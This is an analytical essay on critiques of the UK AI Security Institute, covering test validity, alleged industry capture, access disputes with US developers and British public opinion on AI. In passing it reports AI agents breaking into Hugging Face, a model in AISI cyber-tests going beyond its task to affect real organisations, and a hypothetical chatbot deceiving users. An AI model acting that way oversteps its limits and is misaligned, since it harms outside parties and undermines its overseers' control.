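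The experts disagreed about how far better tests could solve these problems. Six doubted that anyone could set meaningful pass marks, especially outside a narrow use, while others thought it possible with enough research. One suggested copying aviation, where regulators define safety for a category of aircraft instead of for all aircraft. Another pointed out that the hazards of flying are specific and easier to identify than those of a general-purpose model.

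Sixteen interviews are too few to establish what the whole field thinks, and an institute that had already argued for a broad view of safety chose the interviewees. The agreement between developers and outsiders is still some evidence, since companies gain little by admitting that their tests prove less than the public might assume. Some of the complaints have become dated since 2024, particularly those about static question-and-answer exams. The point about settings has probably become more important, because an AI agent can do very different amounts of damage depending on which accounts and tools its owner connects.

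In May 2026 the institute published a briefing that found a similar weakness in estimates of the productivity gains from AI in British public services, where government estimates of possible savings run as high as £45 billion a year. Most studies count time or money saved and leave out the quality and fairness of the service, according to *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026). *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) reports that some studies rely on workers' own guesses about time saved and don't let them answer that a task took longer.

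Parker, an associate director at the institute, gives the example of social workers who use AI to transcribe meetings. They felt it could improve the speed and quality of their work and leave more time for the people they help. But some managers implied that they might use the extra time to raise caseloads, which could leave staff more stressed and drive some out of the profession. A study that measured only the time saved would get the same result whether or not caseloads rose. The briefing doesn't assess AISI or its tests, but it makes the methodological objection harder to dismiss as hostility to AI, because the same reasoning can also show that dangers were exaggerated or that a narrow study missed benefits.

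### Why some critics want more than better tests

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, extended this argument in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle how to hold AI companies to account or how society should govern a technology that may transform it. They wanted safety work to consider AI's wider effects on society and the values of many different groups. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes this as placing a technical system's risks within the larger social systems it belongs to.

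In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar told a Stanford workshop that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). He does not want to replace engineers with social scientists.

A hypothetical case shows why he thinks both are necessary. If a company's tests showed its new chatbot deceiving users in 2% of conversations, its engineers might know how to lower the figure, but whether the company delayed the launch to do so would depend on its competitors, its sales targets and the law. A report on the model alone would leave out those conditions.

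Dylan Hadfield-Mennell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the same workshop a mathematical reason to worry about what tests omit. He and Simon Zhuang studied an agent that cares about many things but can only tell a machine to improve some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps improving the listed things eventually makes the agent arbitrarily badly off, because it takes from everything not on the list. In Hadfield-Mennell's second reading of the result, each item matters to a different person, and anyone whose concern is missing from the list ends up worse off rather than just missing out on the benefits.

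If developers train models to do well on a fixed set of tests, harms outside the tests might grow for a similar reason. Audience members questioned how well the proof fits real systems, since it treats the things people care about as independent of one another. Safety work may often reduce discrimination too, or at least not increase it. The result is more useful as a warning about optimising heavily for narrow tests than as a prediction about AISI's evaluations.

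A practical weakness of Lazar and Nelson's proposal is that a testing team has no obvious place to stop if the system under evaluation includes the company, the market and the law. Weidinger and colleagues' approach is easier to use because an evaluator can pick one risk and study it at each of the three layers.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that even well-run model evaluations cannot by themselves prevent harm in the settings where models are used, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies that make the models. In the invented benefits office, the person with that expertise might be a welfare adviser who knows why people with irregular hours file odd-looking claims.

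The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee made this argument to officials early on, when it recommended that the US AI Safety Institute treat safety as a broad field covering both engineering and social concerns.

### Dangers that travel with the model

Defenders of model testing can accept most of this and still think AISI is doing the right job. Some dangers exist wherever a model is used. If a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, any user can direct it at any network. When a model has millions of users, evaluators can conclude that some will be malicious without studying each one. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them.

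Capability also limits some kinds of harm. If a model cannot write working attack code in a laboratory, it will not write it in a hospital. Davies and Birtwistle are right that risk doesn't simply grow with capability, but it does so much more for hacking and weapons than for benefit fraud checks.

The limit is only as reliable as the test, because evaluators may not have seen the model at its best. Even for weapons, they have to measure how much further a person gets with the model than with an internet search, by giving people a realistic task and comparing the results. The most informative tests for extreme misuse therefore also need human participants. Government institutes know this, and AISI studies how people respond to AI as well as testing models alone.

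Testing the model also has an advantage of scale that critics recognise. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that one foundation model's failures could cascade through hundreds of applications. A central body could not feasibly check every use. If a proper study of each of the 1,500 or more public AI contracts took two evaluators one month, AISI's 100 or so technical staff would need about two and a half years to study them all, and could test no frontier models in that time. By then many of the systems would have changed, and private companies' uses of AI would still be unchecked.

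The British government has begun to spread this work more widely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how ministers might support a market of independent firms that check AI systems. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, which looks after Britain's measurement standards, asked for evidence on which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that buyers need to know the conditions of a test and how far its results apply in their own setting, because the same system may run on different data and with different amounts of human oversight.

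Outside checkers can only assess systems they know about, though. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) describes the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable. Even an assurance firm with an excellent method can't help a claimant if the benefits office never discloses that it has a screening tool.

The methodological objection matters less while AISI only advises than it would if Parliament gave its tests legal force. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged how readily governments could use evaluations for three purposes, and ranked them in this order: exploring what new models can do, investigating a particular model or company, and compulsory testing before release. It thought that companies would train their models to pass compulsory tests. AISI's current work is roughly the first of these. If ministers do make testing compulsory,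 a council or benefits office choosing software could take a pass as a safety certificate. The office would still have to find out how often its own tool accuses honest people, because AISI's report on the underlying model would not include that information.

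## The objection that institutes adopt the developers' view of risk

Some critics think the companies whose models AISI tests had too much say in what it looks for, which matters if councils may one day treat its results as safety certificates. They argue that a small expert body that uses developers' vocabulary, needs their permission, hires their former staff and signs partnerships with them will come to see danger much as developers do, even if everyone involved is honest. These critics rarely allege bribes or orders.

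Political scientists call the extreme version of this regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term for cases where industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare ahead of the public's, but they accept that ordinary industry participation is an important part of making policy. They interviewed 17 experts about American AI policy, and 15 named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, as a channel for industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named information management.

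These interviews show what informed people worry about, not how often capture happens. They also concern regulation, and AISI has no rules to weaken. A captured testing institute would instead do damage by choosing convenient subjects, softening its results or withholding them.

### A vocabulary that developers helped to write

The term "frontier AI" spread through policy after July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used it for very capable foundation models that might prove able to severely harm the public. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research laboratory. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The others mostly came from universities and think tanks. Jade Leung, one of the six lead authors, was then at OpenAI and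 later became one of AISI's leaders.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in the same month, and the British government soon used "frontier AI" in its goals for the Bletchley summit. That year, a policy researcher warned in a forum post, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, that industry seemed to have "converged on this term", so people who used "frontier AI" might sound more sympathetic to industry than they were.

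Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition of "frontier AI", even dangerous ones such as software that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws suited those better. The Dutch tax authority's risk model would also fall outside the definition. An institute that takes frontier AI as its subject has therefore excluded many documented harms before anyone compares their importance with that of a cyber-attack.

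But the British government did not adopt the definition in full, since AISI's first remit included bias and some narrow systems. The vocabulary can help explain why AISI doesn't test welfare software, but not why ministers later told it not to focus on bias, since frontier models can be biased too.

The term is also vague. Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that might be dangerous, while most people now use it for the newest and most capable ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a law using the phrase without a definition would have an unacceptably uncertain scope. The vagueness probably gives developers an advantage in arguments about which models count, because they know best what their models can do.

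The paper's recommendations are harder to explain as industry self-interest. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They proposed compulsory reporting, outside scrutiny of models and protection for whistleblowers, and they considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to develop one. They also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and treat frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies.

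Critics reply that a licence costs a large company little and may keep smaller rivals out, so the company can sincerely ask for strict rules and still profit from them.

### Concentrated power and "safety washing"

Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, made the argument about power to ministers and company executives at the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak objected that people there spoke as if ever larger models were inevitable and larger always meant more capable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and private data, and a few companies control most of the supply. Kak named Nvidia for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services. A government that accepts the race for scale and asks only how to make it safe strengthens those companies.

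Kak called this concentration bad for innovation, national security and democracy, and warned that it creates single points of failure in the financial system. Kak also asked who would be safe. On this view, safety has to mean protecting the people on whom companies and governments use AI, so evaluators should examine systems where they operate. Focusing on frontier AI should not give existing products "a clean chit".

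The AI Now Institute later made a related criticism of talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *The AGI Mythology*, AI Now argues that such talk adds a "veneer of inevitability", by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, and gives governments an excuse not to act.

Kak's evidence about market power is good, and it points to a real gap, since none of the research areas AISI lists covers whether a few companies have too much control. But it doesn't show that the companies shaped AISI's remit. Governments usually give questions about monopoly to a competition authority, and might have done so here even if developers had no contact with the institute.

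Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, made a harsher accusation three weeks after the summit. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe argued that world leaders had lent their legitimacy to an approach to safety that came mostly from inside the companies and tries to make a model's answers more reliable and acceptable. Like Weidinger and colleagues, Dobbe drew on safety engineering to argue that reliable software can still be part of an unsafe system.

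Dobbe's technical argument goes like this:

1. Software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and so nobody can sign it off.
2. Large language models are this complex by design.
3. The danger grows when other businesses build products on a model and its developer won't let them look inside.
4. A "safe frontier model" is therefore a contradiction in terms, and certifying one would mislead people.

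Dobbe also thought certification would help companies keep their models secret. He expected AI companies to retest their models until they got the result they wanted, and compared them to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered contaminated peanuts to be retested until a test came back negative, in a case in which nine people died. Dobbe also accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. Time magazine supported the charge that summer when it reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

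OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which weaker models could not have done. This counts against Dobbe's claims that the real dangers of complex models had nothing to do with "capabilities" and that only science fiction offered proof of the extreme scenarios. The incident fits the rest of Dobbe's argument, though, because OpenAI had built a system it did not understand well enough to contain. Dobbe's warning about certificates applies more to a possible future law than to AISI, which has refused to certify anything since its founding. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which Dobbe wrote with Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes the argument further and describes government complicity as well as industry interference.

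### Access that depends on consent

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so it has a reason not to embarrass a company that could withdraw access. Kak said at Bletchley that the companies' voluntary promises would stay "fragile" until lawmakers turned them into rules. Kak also asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and whether evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to be independent.

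Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that being part of government has probably made it easier for AISI to negotiate access, because companies that refuse may face tougher rules. They also mention press reports from 2024 that some companies had not cooperated with AISI, which AISI denied.

AISI lost early access to an Anthropic model in September 2026, but developers were not the main cause. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved users, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organisations did have access. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations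 for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) adds that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model that week.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request partly "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day. Both companies had just released new models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI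 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

Washington reversed the decision on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer than 17 days, because it had already been without it for 23 days when the request became public.

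The influence in this case came from the US government. OpenAI had let AISI test Astra only weeks earlier, and Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to widen access, so there is little sign that either company wanted to exclude British testers. But both companies are American, and Anthropic appears to have followed the request. Kak was right that the arrangement was fragile, though for a reason the speech did not mention. Even if Parliament gave AISI a legal right of access, the US government could still force American developers to break one country's rules to obey the other's. It had already used export controls in June to stop foreigners using two Anthropic models.

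British ministers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a US administration that mostly prefers AI companies to regulate themselves, and this may also have affected AISI's remit. Three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, Peter Kyle announced that AISI would not focus on bias. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Kyle gave other reasons, but the wish to please Washington explains the change at least as well as pressure from developers does.

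### Shared staff and donors

Moves from AI companies to government institutes are easy to document. Araujo, Fort and Guest name two of the most influential recruits, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Both had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. Christiano, who joined the American institute, pioneered a method of training models on human feedback. Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked on having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Leung and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also have links to the industry.

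People who trained in the same laboratories may share assumptions about which dangers are interesting and which are other people's responsibility. Seven of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised a similar concern when they spoke of cultural capture through status. An engineer who has spent ten years on model behaviour will probably think of a model misbehaving before thinking of a benefits office that doesn't answer the phone.

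But these people don't reliably defend their old employers. Butcher reports that Irving, who has since left AISI, said in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Hogarth wrote a newspaper article in 2023 urging governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI", and was appointed a few weeks later. The government announced at the time that Hogarth had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

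A record of which staff left AISI for which developer, and what they had worked on at AISI, would be better evidence than a list of previous employers. AISI pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so some of its staff may hope for a job with a company whose models they are testing.

Dobbe also wrote, citing Politico, that policy fellows backed by billionaires had "infiltrated" the British and American governments and promoted an agenda of existential risk. Dobbe said most of the donors followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members who worry about human extinction. The donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022.

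Donors who pay for policy staff do get more attention for the problems they care about, and critics can fairly object to that influence on the agenda. But these donors are philanthropists, a group that only partly overlaps with developers. Some of them held shares in AI companies, and some also paid for campaigns to restrict those companies. AISI itself is publicly funded.

### Partnerships with companies and defence bodies

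AISI's agreements with developers are mainly about testing and research, but the government has also signed broader ones. On the day Kyle renamed AISI, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its AI in public services. In July 2025 they signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered investment in Britain. The department that ran AISI was therefore seeking supply deals and investment from the companies AISI was testing. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, where it sits alongside a taskforce whose job is to spread the use of AI.

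This conflict of interest affects ministers more than testers. A minister who hopes that Claude or ChatGPT will save billions of pounds has a motive to prefer good news about them. The agreements show that the motive exists, but not that any minister acted on it.

AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory raises a different worry, because it brings the institute closer to a buyer of AI rather than a seller. Responding to the 2025 announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that large AI companies were moving their frontier models into defence and intelligence work. Khlaaf warned that these models are vulnerable to cyber-attack and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the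 name of security and clear systems before they were ready.

Khlaaf wanted the kind of independent evaluation that engineers use where failures kill people, "insulated from industry partnerships". The announcement shows that the partnership exists, but gives little detail about how strict its tests would be. A defence laboratory has good reasons to look hard for flaws in systems that soldiers will rely on, but also to keep its findings secret, so the public may never learn whether Khlaaf was right.

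Khlaaf's demand for insulation also has a drawback. As long as AISI has no legal right to see unreleased models, refusing all partnerships with developers would limit it to testing models the public can already buy or download.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union is a useful comparison because its AI Office has legal powers and does not depend on companies' goodwill in the same way. In 2024 Araujo, Fort and Guest described the office as the only institute of this kind whose work was explicitly part of a regulatory process. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other, more burdensome ways.

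Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand companies, academics, civil-society groups and others, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyber-attacks
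- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale use of persuasion or deception to distort what people believe or do

This is close to AISI's list of subjects. The drafters' November 2024 version also included large-scale discrimination, but in the third draft, in March 2025, they moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list that companies could merely consider.

Digital-rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that companies would seldom look for harms they were free to ignore. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest, saying the text did too little to protect reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that the drafters were making optional what the law treated as essential. Corporate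 Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said that the large developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

The drafters kept the short list, but the final code also requires a company to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when it works out which other large-scale risks its model poses. The legal case for the short list is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Old and simple software can discriminate too, so discrimination fits that definition less easily than help with a bioweapon does. Critics can reply that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that the company itself makes the first judgement about whether a threat to rights is serious enough to count.

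The European case weakens the argument that AISI adopted developers' view of risk because it relied on them for voluntary access. The drafters were outside government, consulted far more widely than AISI's founders did, and wrote for an office that can demand information by law, yet they settled on much the same list of dangers. Perhaps independent experts keep reaching this list because it is a sensible one for testing models, or perhaps developers' influence on what counts as a serious risk extends beyond any one institute. Not every developer liked the result, since Meta refused to sign the code.

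### Shared vocabulary and proven capture

Defenders of government institutes say that institutes must be close to developers to learn anything useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, when a developer can still fix them cheaply. Outside researchers would have found some of these flaws only after release, when criminals could look for them too. Developers also benefit, because they receive expert testing at public expense.

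AISI has also published findings unfavourable to a developer. In August 2026 it reported on tests in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The report also reflected badly on AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then but no longer is.

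Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. The American request explains this better than a wish to punish AISI does, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report on AISI's website. But one case doesn't settle the matter, and Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded company, may mind such reports less than its rivals would.

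The claim that catastrophic risk is the developers' preferred subject also conflicts with the bills that people worried about catastrophe have supported. In California in 2024 they backed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models and held developers responsible for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Jones reports that in Britain the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill for the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit developing superintelligent AI. Developers who hope to build superintelligence gain nothing from a ban on it. These proposals also count against the AI Now Institute's view that talk of very powerful AI gives governments an excuse to do nothing, although few governments have yet passed such laws.

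Developers disagree about such rules, too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked governments in September 2026 to slow the pace of frontier development. A developer's position on a policy is therefore poor evidence of whether the policy reflects capture or serves the public interest.

To show that AISI was captured, critics would need a case in which a developer's influence led AISI to accept something the developer wanted and the public did not. Shared terminology, staff who used to work for developers, and signed agreements make such a case more likely but don't establish one. Kak, Khlaaf and Dobbe don't cite one in the texts discussed here, which all date from AISI's first 16 months. Ministers publicly removed bias from AISI's remit, and no critic has produced a document showing that a developer asked them to.

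The absence of a known case offers limited reassurance because AISI publishes only part of its work. If it had dropped a finding to keep a company's cooperation, outsiders could not tell from its publications.

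## The objection that narrow remits weaken public legitimacy

Even if no developer had influenced AISI's remit, critics could still ask who chose it and on whose behalf. A public body has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its authority, even if they dislike some of its decisions. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, wrote that legitimacy can come from citizens having a real say in decisions or from the decisions serving them well. A fire brigade's legitimacy comes mostly from putting out fires, while a local council's depends more on elections.

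Critics who say that a narrow remit costs AISI legitimacy are making up to three claims:

- The people whom AI affects most had no part in choosing the risks that AISI studies.
- The public's own priorities differ from AISI's.
- A body that ignores everyday harm will lose the public trust it needs.

Any one of these could be true if the other two were false, and different evidence bears on each.

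### Who took part at Bletchley, and who didn't

About 150 government and industry leaders attended the Bletchley summit, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign-policy think tank, listed China, Brazil, India and Indonesia among the governments Britain had brought on board. Those four countries have about two-fifths of the world's people, so the guest list was broad if governments can speak for their citizens.

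Critics of the UK government's AI summit questioned who was involved and which harms were discussed. Katy Bell of the TUC, which helped to organise the open letter, said in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape AI's future. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, told Scientific American that the main conversations left out the harm AI does to data labellers, the workers who prepare the examples that models learn from.

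Defenders of the summit had reasons for keeping it small. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) warned beforehand that including everyone makes it harder to move quickly. Only a few rich countries and laboratories could build frontier AI, which is a reason to invite them first, but others should also be consulted because the risks might reach everybody. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a University of Southampton commentary, argued that the focus on catastrophe had made the summit's poor inclusivity worse, but it welcomed the involvement of technology executives because rules are unlikely to work without their support.

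Inviting more people to the Bletchley summit would probably not have changed AISI's remit. Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened, and ministers wrote its founding paper. Ministers also removed bias from the remit in 2025, apparently without consulting the public. The legitimacy complaint is better directed at those two decisions than at the summit's guest list.

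The AI Fringe, a separate series of events open to the public, tried to make up for the summit's narrowness. It ran in London and elsewhere in the UK from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Its partners came from universities, companies and civil society, and some of them, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, later edited a joint paper on what they had heard. The civil-society contributors asked for public participation in the institutions that make decisions about AI, and named AISI as one of them. The paper's foreword, written a year before Kyle's announcement, was hopeful because the government's then latest plans for regulating AI mentioned bias and discrimination.

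The US AI Safety Institute gave civil society a more formal role. In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology. Members joined working groups on technical guidance, such as how to test models for dangerous abilities. They advised the institute but did not set its priorities. Wired reported in March 2025 that the government had sent members a new agreement without the earlier references to safety and fairness, and as advisers they had no power to stop the change.

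Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, has since accepted much of the criticism of Bletchley. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he praised Bletchley as a moment of British leadership but called it "a very insular, elite conversation", in which about 250 people discussed very long-term risks. He had just come back from the AI summit in Delhi, which drew 250,000 people, including faith leaders, and he thought the talk there was closer to people's "lived experience".

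The comparison makes Delhi look better than it should, because most of those 250,000 people presumably came to listen or see the exhibits and had no more say over policy than people who stayed at home. Nadesalingam complains in the opinion article *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that the summits have become a showcase for companies selling AI and that academics have lost their place. Narayan gave child safety and violence against women and girls as examples of harms that people face now. AISI already works on child sexual abuse images, so Narayan could welcome the change of subject without promising to return bias to its remit.

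### What people in Britain worry about

The most careful British survey on everyday uses of AI is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The two institutes first ran the survey in 2022/23. For the second wave, they invited 5,650 members of a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 3,513 took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone, some because they don't use the internet. The researchers recruited extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills or from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

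The survey covered eight uses of AI, including cancer scans, driverless cars and police facial recognition. AI that assesses people's eligibility for welfare benefits worried 59%, up from 44% in the first wave, although only 18% had heard of it. The researchers caution that the two waves had different samples, so the rise suggests a trend but doesn't prove one. Half of the public felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did.

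The researchers report that 67% of people had experienced harm a few times, but they asked about online scams, deepfakes, false information and violent or hateful content that *may* have been made with AI. For each type of content, at least a fifth of people weren't sure. Scams are also a poor example of a harm that AISI neglects, because its work on criminal misuse includes fraud.

The survey supports the critics on representation. But it can't show that people would choose different priorities for AISI, because the researchers did not ask them to weigh these worries against bioweapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. Someone who dislikes welfare software may be even more afraid of a cyber-attack on banks.

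Polls suggest that an institute working on security is not at odds with public concern. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The same people also distrusted AI in everyday life, and only 8% said they would trust it with every task. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, a study with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, found that 59% saw AI as a risk to national security, compared with 45% who saw it as a risk to society and 39% to the economy.

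Polls in 2026 also found worries that fall outside AISI's remit and don't fit a simple contrast between bias and catastrophe. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that, of 2,000 adults interviewed in April, 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. AISI does some research on AI and the economy, but it can't do much about unemployment by testing models.

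YouGov also interviewed people in Britain in 2026 using open questions. 32% brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. AI wrote the topic descriptions, and sorting the answers differently could easily change the six-point gap. Still, people mentioned both unprompted, which is a point in favour of a remit that covers both.

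### How the question changes the answer

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters interviewed between 29 May and 3 June. Defenders of AISI could cite the 27% who, when asked directly, said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while critics could cite the finding that only 6% chose AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as important, only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI as important.

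Asking people how concerned they are also makes it easy for them to express concern, because they give up nothing by doing so. In YouGov's British poll, more than half of the 75% who expressed concern were only "somewhat" concerned. Far fewer people mention AI when they have to name the main threats. In an older British poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, the leading concerns were climate change (58%), nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%), with AI well behind.

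A poll may find little concern about discrimination by AI partly because few people recognise the subject, just as few have heard of AI in the benefits system. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Pew would not use a term such as "algorithmic bias" with the general public. For some questions about AI, around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when Pew offers that option.

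The direction of public opinion on AI is much safer to rely on than any one percentage, because it can stay the same when the wording of the question changes. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that more people were negative than positive in all five. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

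Fear of extinction is also not confined to one political camp. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Liberals are also more likely to support action against discrimination, which means many people must hold both concerns.

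Some critics want AISI to follow the public and others want it to listen to the people most at risk, but the surveys show that these aims sometimes conflict. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 91% thought facial recognition useful in policing and only 39% were concerned about it. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned. That group had only 198 people, giving a margin of error of roughly seven points, but the 18-point gap is far too wide to be chance. An institute that took its priorities from majority opinion would probably put facial recognition near the bottom of its list, although Black people have good reason to fear a false match.

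### Whether the remit affects trust

AISI seldom deals with the public, so it could lose the public's trust and keep testing. The loss would matter later, for instance if AISI warned people about a new kind of AI fraud and they ignored the warning. But ministers have also given AISI a role in building trust. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government was working on "the building blocks of trust" and named public-sector capability first, "not least through the AI Security Institute". If ministers cite AISI's work to reassure people about AI in general, critics can reasonably reply that AISI doesn't examine the systems people deal with at the benefits office.

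Trust in those systems is low. In a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta, only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

None of the polls described here reports a link between that distrust and AISI's remit, and the timing doesn't suggest one. Concern about AI in welfare rose between the two waves of the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, and the second wave ended in November 2024, when AISI's written remit still included bias. Attitudes have worsened since. RAi UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, reports from a June survey of 2,055 UK adults that people have become more negative over three years and are choosing to limit their use of AI. AISI's remit narrowed during those years, but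 most of those people have probably never heard of AISI, and there were also a great many news stories about scams, job losses and runaway agents.

When researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% a way to appeal against AI's decisions and 61% information about how AI had reached them. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for independent oversight in a later poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argues that AI has to be "safe before sale" if the public is to trust it. A wider remit would not give AISI the power to provide any of this, so the polls are a much better argument for a regulator than for widening the remit.

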